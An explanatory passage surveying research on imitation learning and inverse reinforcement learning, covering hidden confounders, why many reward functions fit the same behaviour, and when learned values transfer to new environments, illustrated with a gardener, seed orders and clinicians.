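Ortega and colleagues can train a system to treat its actions correctly if an expert is available to say, after the system acts, what she would have done at that point. A finished record can't replace her. If the system opens box 2 in a game where she opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next, and another recording that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize elsewhere. The researchers stress that this is "not a problem of data sparsity", because it remains even if the record contains every possible sequence.

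The problem disappears if the system can learn the hidden variable some other way. If the frog croaks, the system knows as much as the expert, and conditioning on its own action gives the same answer as intervening. Ortega and colleagues expect many real tasks to provide observations informative enough to make the error negligible.

### Which experts can be copied anyway

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when a hidden reason does no harm, in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. In their example, a drone films a highway from above. It records the positions and speeds of the cars (Z) and how one driver accelerates (X). It can't see the tail light of the car in front (L), which the driver watches. Nobody records how well the drive goes by the driver's own standards (Y).

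Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim's test, the π-backdoor criterion, starts from a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. We delete the arrows that leave the action X, so any remaining connection between X and the result Y must come from information behind the action, not from the action's effects. The criterion is met if the imitator can see a set of variables that accounts for all of this connection, so that X and Y are independent once we know those variables. In that case, an imitator that copies how often the expert takes each action, given those variables, gets the same distribution of results as the expert. If there is no such set, no recipe works for every system that fits the diagram.

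The highway example fails the test if the tail light affects both the driver's action and its outcome. In the numerical version, every variable is 0 or 1, the light is on half the time whatever the traffic, and the right action depends on the light. The driver always scores 1. A clone that perfectly matches the recorded frequencies averages 0.5, because it takes each action equally often regardless of the light.

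The highway example passes the test if the light affects the result only through the driver's actions. The clone still can't determine why the driver accelerates at some times and not others, but that doesn't matter, because the same mixture of actions leads to the same mixture of results.

Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the light matters to Y. Y stands for what the driver cares about, so whoever draws the diagram must already know something about the driver's values. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, call it a strong assumption that the learner is given the diagram. Some cases that fail the test can still be solved using the actual frequencies in a record, but that calculation needs the diagram too.

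Extra information can also make imitation worse. In another version, the drone sees a car on the left braking. That car reacts to the same tail light and also to the weather, which affects Y. An imitator that used only Z reproduced the distribution of the expert's results almost exactly, with a total difference of 0.0018. When it also used the left-hand car's braking, the difference was 0.2937. If that car brakes in fine weather, the tail light was probably on, so knowing about the braking creates a link between the weather and the driver's action, which more data wouldn't remove.

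*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies the idea to harder tasks, such as steering a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. The imitator can't see which way the robot's body faces. It has a compass, but a hidden wind disturbs both the compass and the robot. Imitators that used every reading learned to turn when the compass moved, and ran into walls when the wind changed. They almost never reached the goal. Two new methods left out the compass, in line with the causal diagram, and averaged 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across the tasks. But the researchers supplied the diagram, and both methods also practised in the maze. Plain cloning with the right inputs reached 89 per cent of the expert's success in a medium maze but 71 per cent in a large one, because small errors still built up.

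### Working out the secret along the way

Ana knows that her pot drains badly. The film doesn't show this, but a machine could find out by noticing how long the soil stays wet. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies hidden facts like this one, which stay fixed for a whole run and become clearer as it goes on. The paper proves that a learner trained on the consequences of its own actions can eventually match the expert's average score if the hidden fact can be inferred from the history and early mistakes can be corrected.

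A learner trained only on recordings has no such guarantee. It can use history to guess the hidden fact, but once it starts acting, that history includes its own actions, which it treats as the expert's. In a version of the five-armed game, such a learner sometimes repeated its first, random choice for 2,000 steps and succeeded in only a fifth of the runs. A slight change in the feedback's reliability or the expert's error rate could determine whether it failed. An expert who made more mistakes was often safer to learn from, because the learner then drew weaker conclusions from its own actions.

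They found a similar pattern with a simulated robot that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, while the learner could only tell whether it was going too fast or too slow. Giving a clone the last five time steps made it perform worse. DAgger, which consults the expert during learning, did not decline sharply and eventually predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

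*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares copying an expert who sees everything with learning from limited observations alone, and finds that the better choice depends on how randomly the hidden part of the situation changes. In other cases, the expert doesn't know about the hidden influence either, such as a draught that nudges a robot arm. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats such influences as noise that the learner shouldn't copy, and uses earlier parts of each recording to separate them from the expert's real reasons.

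### When the hidden facts change

A system that can see the hidden variable when it acts may still be unable to use the record. Suppose a film shows a waiter bringing dish A to 70 guests and dish B to 30. Each guest wore a red or blue badge that told the waiter which dish to bring, but the film doesn't show the badges. A machine that replaces the waiter can see them. If it knows that 70 per cent of the filmed guests wore red, it can work out that red means A. If it doesn't know the proportions, it can't tell whether 70 per cent wore red and red means A, or 30 per cent wore red and red means B, and if it guesses wrong it will bring every guest the wrong dish.

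Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*. They allow the mix of hidden contexts to differ between record and use by an unknown amount. If the context affects what is good but not what happens next, two experts can leave identical records even though one expert's policy is the worst possible by the other's standards. If the context affects only what happens next, and every context met in use also occurred in the record, any policy that reproduces the recorded frequencies of situations and actions is optimal. So a hidden fact about drainage is easier to deal with than a hidden fact about what Ana wants, because the effects of drainage show in the soil.

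Tennenholtz and colleagues could still use such records when the learner received a true reward signal while acting, which passive observation does not provide. They proved that the learner then converges to an optimal policy, and tested the method in simulations of helping people dress and recommending content.

### Misreading the doctors

Hidden information can make a watcher wrong about people's values as well as about the world. Suppose 1,000 patients have an illness, half of them severely, and the files don't record severity. Doctors can see it, and they give a strong drug mainly to the severe cases. The strong drug makes everybody who takes it sick for a month. These invented figures show how many patients get each drug and how many of them survive:

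| | Strong drug | Weak drug |
|---|---:|---:|
| Severe cases | 450 patients, 70% survive | 50 patients, 40% survive |
| Mild cases | 50 patients, 96% survive | 450 patients, 96% survive |
| Survival in the files | 72.6% | 90.4% |
| Survival if everybody got the drug | 83% | 68% |

Giving everybody the strong drug instead of the weak one would raise survival by 15 points, even though in the files it appears to lower survival by about 18.

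Now let the watcher infer what the doctors care about. Say each survivor is worth w points and each month of sickness costs h. The doctors used the two drugs equally often, and under the usual choice model of inverse reinforcement learning that means the drugs have equal scores:

0.726w − h = 0.904w, so h = −0.178w.

Without a column for severity, if the doctors value survival, then h must be negative, meaning they like making patients sick. If they dislike sickness, then w must be negative, meaning they want patients to die. With that column, their behaviour would make sense, because they mostly give the strong drug to patients it helps and spare the others the sickness.

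A machine that relied on the files to maximise survival would give everybody the weak drug, and 68 per cent would survive, compared with 81.5 per cent under the doctors. A clone would give each drug to a random half of the patients, and 75.5 per cent would survive.

A sensible watcher would suspect that some information was missing, and *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much. The method looks for the smallest hidden factor for each patient that would make the recorded choices look nearly optimal. On real intensive-care records, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning matched 63 per cent of the clinicians' actions, and adding the hidden factors raised this to 89 per cent. When the researchers removed all the medical measurements and left only the time, the factors had to be more than twice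 as large, so their size responds to missing information.

But the method assumes that the doctors are right. A large enough hidden factor can explain any sequence of actions, including a series of mistakes. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) instead infers the priorities that most clinicians share and flags decisions that depart from them as poor care. An unusual treatment might therefore count as an error under this method and as a sign of an incomplete chart under the first. The treatment records are not enough to determine which it is.

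### What a confounded record can still bound

Even if everyone agrees that survival is what counts, the files only give a range for how many patients would survive if everybody took the strong drug. Half the patients took it, and 72.6 per cent of them survived. The other half might all have died on it or all have lived, so overall survival would be between 36.3 and 86.3 per cent. For the weak drug, the range is 45.2 to 95.2 per cent. The ranges overlap, so they don't settle which drug is better, and a million more files wouldn't narrow them. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes this approach, called partial identification, as a way to avoid the strong assumptions that a single estimate needs.

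*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) extended the lower limit to long sequences of decisions. For each action, the method uses the recorded results for the cases where the demonstrator took that action. For the rest, it assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next situation. The learner then picks the policy with the highest lower limit.

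They tested this on twelve Atari games with part of the screen hidden from the learner. In Pong, the demonstrator shot at the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so central shots looked better in the recorded play than they were. A standard learner lost by 20.8 points on average, while their learner won by 21.0. Across all the games, their learner averaged 104 per cent of the demonstrator's performance on a normalised scale, compared with 10 per cent for the standard learner.

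The games suit the method because the researchers hid things that the demonstrator looked at but that a good player of Pong, for instance, doesn't need. This isn't true of severity in the drug example. The weak drug has the highest guaranteed minimum, at 45.2 per cent against 36.3, so a cautious learner would give it to everybody, and 68 per cent would survive. That is well above the guaranteed minimum, but the weak drug is the worse of the two, and the doctors' patients did better.

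Narrower limits require an assumption about how strong the hidden influence could be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that sensitivity analysis uses a number, Γ, to cap how much the hidden variable can change the odds of receiving a treatment. If Γ is 2, the narrowest limits for the invented patients are 59 to 79 per cent for the strong drug and 86 to 93 for the weak one. The ranges no longer overlap, and the weak drug wrongly looks better. The true Γ is 9, because the odds of getting the strong drug are 9 to 1 for severe cases and 1 to 9 for mild ones, instead of even. The weak drug looks better at any Γ up to about 2.9, so the analysis is useful only to someone who can judge, without help from the files, whether doctors rely on unrecorded signs more heavily than that.

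Records sometimes include a stand-in for the hidden variable, such as a nurse's note that reflects severity. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that suitable stand-ins make valid limits possible, again under assumptions about how they relate to the hidden variable. Where the hidden influence is weak, plain copying, known as behaviour cloning, may be preferable. In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), clinicians preferred the actions of a method designed for hidden confounding when much of the patient's context was missing, but favoured behaviour cloning when the learner had more of that context.

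All these limits apply to recorded results. If the files record survival but not the month of sickness, we can't tell from them how much suffering a new policy would cause. A clone that passes the π-backdoor test would cause about as much suffering as the doctors do. For other policies, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that we can't in general calculate an unrecorded result, even with unlimited data and a correct diagram.

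## How many different values fit the same behaviour?

With complete, unlimited footage of Ana in her kitchen and an exact model of what water does to soil, a machine could predict what she will do there on any morning. It still couldn't determine what she wants, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour.

In the extreme case, a reward function of all zeros fits anything Ana does, because no action is a mistake if every outcome is worth 0. Ng and Russell pointed this out in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. They proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That excludes the all-zero function, but it is a convention for choosing among explanations, not evidence about what Ana values.

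*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) still describes the problem as having infinitely many solutions, however many demonstrations are available. Recent theory often looks for the whole set of reward functions that fit. Lazzati and colleagues instead grade each candidate by how far the expert's total reward falls short of the best possible total under it. A reward function that assigns 0 to everything gets a perfect grade, because the expert's total and the best possible total are both 0.

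Ana's lapses help narrow down her values. She skips watering on 3 of 100 dry mornings, which under the usual choice model with c = 1 means that watering dry soil is worth about 3.5 points more to her than leaving it. If all her rewards were zero, she would water half the time. When someone makes mistakes at a known rate, we can tell how much better one option is for them, and not only which is best. But Skalse and colleagues proved that, even if the model is exactly right, two kinds of change to the reward function, potential shaping and S'-redistribution, leave her behaviour the same.

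### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues propose that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless if every function that fits the data leads to the same result for the intended use. For example, if a film shows someone who never errs, doubling all the scores in a reward function changes neither how well it fits the film nor which policy is best.

Potential shaping, which goes back to work by Ng and colleagues in 1999, passes this test as long as nothing changes. We give each situation s any number we like, Φ(s), and define

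new reward = old reward + γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where s' is the next situation and γ is again the weight on later rewards. Say γ is 0.9, and Φ is 100 for moist soil and 0 otherwise. If Ana gets 1 point whenever the next morning is moist, the change looks drastic:

| Overnight change | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dry to dry | 0 | 0 |
| Dry to moist | 1 | 91 |
| Moist to moist | 1 | −9 |
| Moist to dry | 0 | −100 |

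The new numbers rank policies in the same order as the old ones, even though they seem to describe somebody who loves reviving parched plants and dislikes healthy ones. If the soil starts dry and then stays moist for good, the old total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, and the new total is 91 − 9 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …), which is also 10. The formula takes away on leaving a situation whatever it added on arrival. Only the number for the starting situation is left over, and that is the same for every policy.

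The cancellation works only at the γ we calculated it for. Suppose the machine plans further ahead than Ana and uses γ = 0.99. Under the old reward, keeping the soil moist is worth 100, so the machine waters. Under the new one, keeping it moist is worth 91 − 9 × 99, or −800, and leaving it dry is worth 0, so the machine lets the basil die. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this can happen however small the difference in γ is, provided that actions affect what happens next. A smaller difference requires larger numbers in Φ.

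### Same choice, opposite wishes

S'-redistribution is any change to the reward function that keeps the expected reward of every action in every situation the same. It can lower the reward for one possible outcome of an action and raise it for another.

Suppose a shop offers Ana either a packet of basil seeds, worth 4 points to her, or a surprise packet, which is equally likely to contain mint or chives. The surprise packet is worth 5 points to her whether she values mint at 10 and chives at 0, or mint at 0 and chives at 10. Both reward functions predict that she will prefer the surprise packet and, if c = 1, choose it about 73 per cent of the time. Because the predictions are identical, even a million records of this choice wouldn't show which herb she likes.

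Then the shop changes its mix so that 90 per cent of surprise packets contain mint. The surprise packet is now worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. A machine that orders for Ana should buy the surprise packet if the first function is correct and the basil if the second is, but it has no way to determine which is correct.

Even a small change in the odds can make the surprise packet worth less than the basil. If mint is worth −95 and chives 105, the packet is still worth 5 at equal odds, but only 3 at 51 per cent mint. We can pick any value for the packet at the new odds and find rewards for mint and chives that give it, while keeping the old value at 5. The two rewards are the unknowns in two equations, which have a solution whenever the old and new odds differ.

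Skalse and Abate proved a general version: for any true reward function and any change in the dynamics, we can choose any expected reward for each action whose consequences changed, and some second reward function will produce those values while fitting the original data just as well. The learned reward is therefore essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ. The result covers data from perfect experts, data from experts who make mistakes according to the usual choice model, and any other data that depend only on the expected total score of each action.

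In an example from the same paper, someone walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, with equal chance. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal. A step to the right earns 1 point on average under both. Once the floor is dry, every step goes straight, so a step to the right earns 1 point under the first reward function and −1 under the second. If steps to the left have the same scores with the signs reversed, the two reward functions give every step the same average score on the slippery floor, but on the dry floor the better step is right under the first and left under the second.

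Skalse and Abate show that the learned reward ranks all policies correctly if the dynamics and γ stay the same and the model of the expert's mistakes is right. A machine that waters Ana's plant just as she did, in the same pot, therefore avoids this problem. But a stronger pump changes the dynamics, because "water the plant" now has a different result. A system that can do more than the people it learned from will usually change the dynamics in a similar way.

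These theorems concern what the data can guarantee, and they don't predict that a learner will settle on a perverse reward function. A sensible learner would give almost no weight to the possibility that Ana values mint at −95, but only because of its prior assumptions about people's tastes, since the record of orders can't rule it out. Those assumptions don't help it choose between a liking for mint and a liking for chives, which are equally ordinary.

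Skalse and colleagues note that S'-redistribution disappears if we assume that rewards depend only on the present situation and the action. But under that assumption Ana can't prefer one result of an order to another, unless "mint has arrived" counts as a new situation with its own reward. The ambiguity then returns if nothing she does in that situation shows whether she is pleased.

### What she wants and how well she pursues it

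So far, we have assumed that the learner has an accurate model of how Ana turns her wishes into actions. It usually lacks one, and this creates a second ambiguity. If Ana misses a watering, she might not have cared that morning, or she might have cared and forgotten.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair. One part is a reward function, and the other is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the policy that results from the two together, and many pairs give the same policy. These five all fit Ana's film perfectly:

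| What Ana wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving her should do |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy basil | Sensibly, with some lapses | Keep the basil healthy |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To do exactly what she does, for its own sake | Perfectly | Copy her, lapses included |
| To avoid everything she does | As badly as possible | Never do what she would do |
| Unhealthy basil | The reverse of sensibly, with some lapses | Ruin the basil |

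Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle three pairs degenerate. The last pair is the first with both parts reversed, and the two reversals cancel out. More observation can't separate the five pairs, even in new kitchens with new pots, because each planner can be defined to produce Ana's real behaviour everywhere. The second ambiguity is worse than the first in this respect, because the first can shrink if the learner sees the same person under different dynamics. A machine that makes no assumption about Ana's planner also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. For any policy it follows, some reward function fits her behaviour and makes the policy's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

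Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. They measure how simple something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for Ana's policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 point for whatever this policy does", so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so choosing the simplest pair can't settle whether Ana wants her basil healthy or unhealthy.

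The sensible pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify where Ana goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, a bias in which irrelevant numbers affect people's judgements. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to specify how much the digits changed each offer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair is more complex but don't prove it, because a proof would need an exact definition of a sensible explanation. The comparison also depends on the programming language used to describe the pairs. A language could express the sensible pair in a single character, but only someone who already knew that pair could design it.

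People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to value and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is can't establish what ought to be. A learner needs some of these assumptions too, and can't get them from observed behaviour alone.

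### What happens if the assumption is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning already makes such an assumption, which is that people act optimally or nearly so. This rules out the idea that Ana is trying to ruin her basil. But whenever she errs in a way the model doesn't allow for, the learner treats the error as a preference.

Suppose that repotting the basil improves it nine times in ten, which is worth 1 point, and otherwise kills it, which loses L points. Leaving it in the old pot is worth 0. Ana wrongly believes that half of all repotted plants die, so she never repots hers. Given that belief, her choice shows only that L is more than 1. A machine that assumes she knows the true odds will infer that 0.9 − 0.1L is below 0, so L is more than 9. If L is really 3, repotting is worth 0.6 points and Ana would want it done, but the machine will never repot the plant.

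Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a learner that assumes people make only random mistakes can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or even later. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to the wrong bias, such as giving too much weight to the short term, might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

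Some wrong assumptions do little damage. If the learner is wrong only about c, the number that expresses how close to optimal someone is, Skalse and Abate found that it still ranks all policies correctly. At half the true c, for instance, it just thinks everything matters twice as much. But if it is wrong about the person's γ, or about the dynamics that the person has in mind, there is no such guarantee, however small the error. The assumption that people are perfectly optimal doesn't tolerate any error at all. These are again worst cases. *Human irrationality* (2021) — 

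a paper on learning from biased people — even describes a case where a bias helps. In a small maze with a hole, a rational person walks away from the hole whichever of two reward functions she has, so her path doesn't reveal which it is. An over-optimistic person risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which is up in one case and down in the other. To benefit, though, the learner has to know that she is over-optimistic.

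### Learning how people err

Instead of assuming a particular bias, a learner could try to work out the planner from data. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, while others looked only a few steps ahead, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also came in a version that made random errors. The learner inferred a reward function, and the researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it:

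| Learner's approach | Perfect demonstrator | Same, with random errors | Average over all 12 demonstrators |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumes perfect choices | 87% | 9% | 67% |
| Assumes random errors | 74% | 91% | 80% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 91% | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 89% | 91% | 86% |
| Learns the planner, with no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

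Assuming that the demonstrator was perfect was disastrous when it made random errors. Learning how the demonstrator planned worked better on average than either fixed assumption, but only if the learner had some information about what the demonstrator wanted or how well it planned.

The last row shows the second ambiguity. The learner that had no starting assumption correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions in mazes with new walls, compared with 60 to 64 per cent for the other four. A developer who chose a learner by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was by far the worst at finding out what the behaviour was for.

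Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successes too. Their learners used a neural network to imitate planning, and its inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the biases gained. For the perfect demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the share of reward from about 87 to 98 per cent. The approach also assumes that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. If they do, one could watch somebody play games with an agreed goal, learn how they err, and use that to interpret their other choices. But people have rules of thumb for particular tasks, and someone who plans well at chess may still forget to water their plants.

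### Evidence other than behaviour

Ana can also say what she wants. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than either kind alone, provided each rules out something the other doesn't. If she remarks that she was hoping for mint, that explains the surprise packets. If she says "I forgot" after a dry morning, a learner can treat it as a lapse rather than a sign that she had stopped caring.

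However, a remark is also behaviour, and the degenerate pairs can explain it as easily as they explain Ana's watering. To use it as evidence, the learner has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows what she wants. This is a normative assumption, but a weaker one than assuming that everything she does is nearly optimal.

People don't always assess their own values consistently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed people's assessments. In a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about which of two choices between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A learner's account of those people's mistakes would have depended on whether it recorded their answers before or after they heard the argument.

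## Which observations let learned values carry over to changed circumstances?

When the seed shop changed its surprise packets from half mint to 90 per cent mint, a machine that had only Ana's old orders couldn't determine what to buy. If Ana does the ordering herself for a while after the change, her new orders provide the missing information. She will choose the surprise packet over the basil about 99 per cent of the time if mint is worth 10 points to her and chives 0, and about 5 per cent of the time if those values are reversed. Her tastes haven't changed, but the surprise packet is now much more likely to contain mint, so how often she chooses it shows which herb she prefers.

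### Where two lines cross

Ana's orders under the even mix show that the packet is worth 5 points on average, so the values of mint and chives add up to 10. On a graph with the value of mint along the bottom and the value of chives up the side, all the pairs that add up to 10 form a straight line, and the old orders fit every point on it equally well. Her orders under the new mix give a second, steeper line, where 0.9 times mint plus 0.1 times chives equals 9. The lines cross where mint is worth 10 and chives 0.

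If the new mix were 51 per cent mint, the lines would cross at the same point but be almost parallel. Ana would then choose the surprise packet 75 per cent of the time instead of 73. A learner with a small sample might measure 69 per cent and conclude that mint is worth −5 to her and chives 15. With the 90 per cent mix, the same error in the packet's value would shift the estimate for mint by less than half a point.

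Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version for tasks in which each action affects later choices. They assume the usual choice model and a reward that depends on the situation and the action. Every reward function that fits a person's behaviour in one environment then has the form

R(s, a) = (1/c)·log P(a in s) + V(s) − γ·(average of V over the next situations),

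where V(s) is how good it is to be in s, counting everything that follows. This is the freedom of potential shaping again: any V gives a reward function that fits. Behaviour shows how attractive an action is overall, but not how much of the attraction lies in the action itself and how much in where it leads.

Ana's plant has three possible situations and she has two possible actions, so her reward function consists of six numbers. A film that includes all three situations gives us only three numbers, her probability of watering in each. Filming her again with a pot that drains faster gives us three more probabilities, and the six together can determine her reward function up to a constant added to every score, which doesn't affect her choices. Filming her in the same kitchen with a different γ can also work, for instance when she is about to move out and cares less about later mornings. In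 either case, Cao and colleagues require that any change to the reward function, other than adding a constant, would alter her behaviour in at least one of the two environments.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check this requirement by calculation. For each action, their test places the matrices I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain the two environments' probabilities of moving between situations and I is the identity matrix. It then stacks the pairs for all the actions into one matrix. With n situations, the behaviour fixes the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent columns. For Ana's plant, the required rank is five.

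### How different is different enough?

The rank test is pass or fail, and even the 51 per cent mix would pass this kind of test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly such a test can mislead a learner with limited data. In their example, the expert prefers one of two situations, but her actions have no effect on where she ends up in one environment and almost none in the other. The two environments pass the rank test, yet a reward function with every sign reversed fits the first perfectly and the second almost perfectly, because someone whose actions hardly matter behaves much the same whatever she wants. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a machine trained on the reversed function heads for the wrong situation.

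They therefore measure the angle between the two environments, which in the herb example is the angle between two lines. With more unknowns, the reward functions that fit one environment form a flat space of higher dimension, and two such spaces have several principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one space and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first angle is always zero, because adding a constant to every score doesn't affect behavior in any environment. The second is small if some other change to the reward function would barely affect behavior in either environment.

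Suppose the learned reward function makes each expert's behaviour look optimal to within ε. If θ is the second principal angle, the machine's shortfall in any new environment is at most

ε / (k·sin²(θ/2)),

where k depends on the task and on how the expert chooses. At 10 degrees the bound is about 66 times as high as at a right angle, and at 1 degree about 6,600 times. The factor 1/k can also be enormous. Under the usual choice model it grows exponentially as γ approaches 1, and it is larger for experts who seldom make mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case. In their simulations, walkers crossed a grid with the wind from different directions, and the learned reward worked better under a new wind when the original winds had been strong enough to make the two environments clearly different.

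Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a reward learned in one environment carries over, with some error, to environments close to it. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that a learned reward is unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ, because the two results make different assumptions about the size of rewards. Skalse and Abate allow any size, such as −95 for mint and 105 for chives, while Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour set a limit. If each herb must be worth between 0 and 10 points, moving from 50 to 51 per cent mint can change the value of the packet by at most 0.1. Small changes are therefore fairly safe for a learner that can justify such a limit.

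The most recent result, in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), bounds the shortfall in a new environment by two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but that none of the observed environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those observed environments don't reduce it.

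They tested this with 100 demonstrations from sets of ten random environments. These are the largest shortfalls, in hundredths of a point, over 1,000 new environments:

| What the learner did | Ten evenly varied environments | Ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copied the expert in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Learned a reward function in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Learned a reward function from all ten in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |

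A reward function learned in one environment transferred worse than copying the behavior directly, contrary to the usual hope that learned goals will transfer better. The learned reward did much better than copying only when the learner had seen ten environments that all differed from one another. The advantage nearly disappeared when some of the ten were much more alike than others, but a learner that could choose which environment to watch next recovered part of it.

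### Same wants, same care, same beliefs

These results assume that the person's reward function stays the same, that the learner knows how reliably the person pursues it, and that the learner knows the dynamics or can estimate them. The seed shop shows what happens if any of these assumptions fails. Suppose Ana loved mint before the shop changed its mix, but now chooses the surprise packet only 73 per cent of the time. She may no longer like mint, she may be busy and choosing carelessly, with c at 0.2 instead of 1, or she may not have noticed the new mix. A learner that makes all three assumptions will conclude that mint and chives are worth 5 points each, whichever explanation is true.

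Estimated dynamics are less of a problem if the estimates are good. Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which the rank test must succeed for the result to hold despite a known amount of error. Varied observations also help. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, a 2026 paper, found that stronger changes in the recorded conditions made the learned dynamics model more accurate in new ones. But accurate dynamics aren't enough, because Ana's choices depend on what she believes about the shop.

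Beliefs and values are hard to separate. Suppose a doctor gives a drug only when the chance of an infection exceeds 30 per cent. If the doctor believes that the drug cures an infection with probability b, values a cure at w and puts the harm from side effects at h, then 0.3 × b × w = h. A doctor who thinks the drug always works must rate the side effects at 0.3 of a cure, while one who thinks it works half the time must rate them at 0.15. Anyone who knows either b or h/w can work out the other. Richens and Everitt use known values to infer beliefs in a theorem that Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI safety*. They show that if an agent with known values copes well with enough different interventions, its behaviour reveals its beliefs about causes. Levine adds that recovering both beliefs and values from behaviour alone is impossible without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann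 proved that observing a person in more environments doesn't solve this if the person's way of choosing is unknown.

A learner with only one environment can fill the gap with an assumption. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) studied transfer from one environment to another, including in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their method first fixes the average reward of some reference behaviour in every situation. For Ana, we might assume that leaving the plant alone is worth 0 however wet the soil is. This is harmless in the old kitchen, where every such assumption fits equally well, but a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong policy in a new kitchen.

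### Predicting a choice after an intervention

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an AI agent's behaviour in one environment implies about its choices after someone changes that environment. The observer sees each decision, its circumstances and its results, including the utility Y, a score between 0 and 1 that the agent tries to maximise. The observer can't see the agent's world model, which is its representation of what causes what.

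The analysis assumes that the agent is grounded, meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in the original environment, though it may be wrong about why those effects occur. After an intervention, the agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better under every world model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

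Suppose the intervention sets some variable to the value z, and the agent knows nothing about the individual case before it decides. Bellot and colleagues' first theorem then lets the observer rule out decision d* exactly when there is another decision d for which

E(Y | z, d)·P(z | d) > E(Y | z, d*)·P(z | d*) + 1 − P(z | d*).

P(z | d) is how often the variable has the value z without being forced to when the agent chooses d, and E(Y | z, d) is the average utility in those cases. The data don't show how the other cases would turn out if the variable were forced to z. The left side is calculated as if d would score 0 in all of them, and the right side as if d* would score 1. The observer can rule out d* only if the best case for d* is worse than the worst case for d. If the agent does see some context, a similar condition applies within each context.

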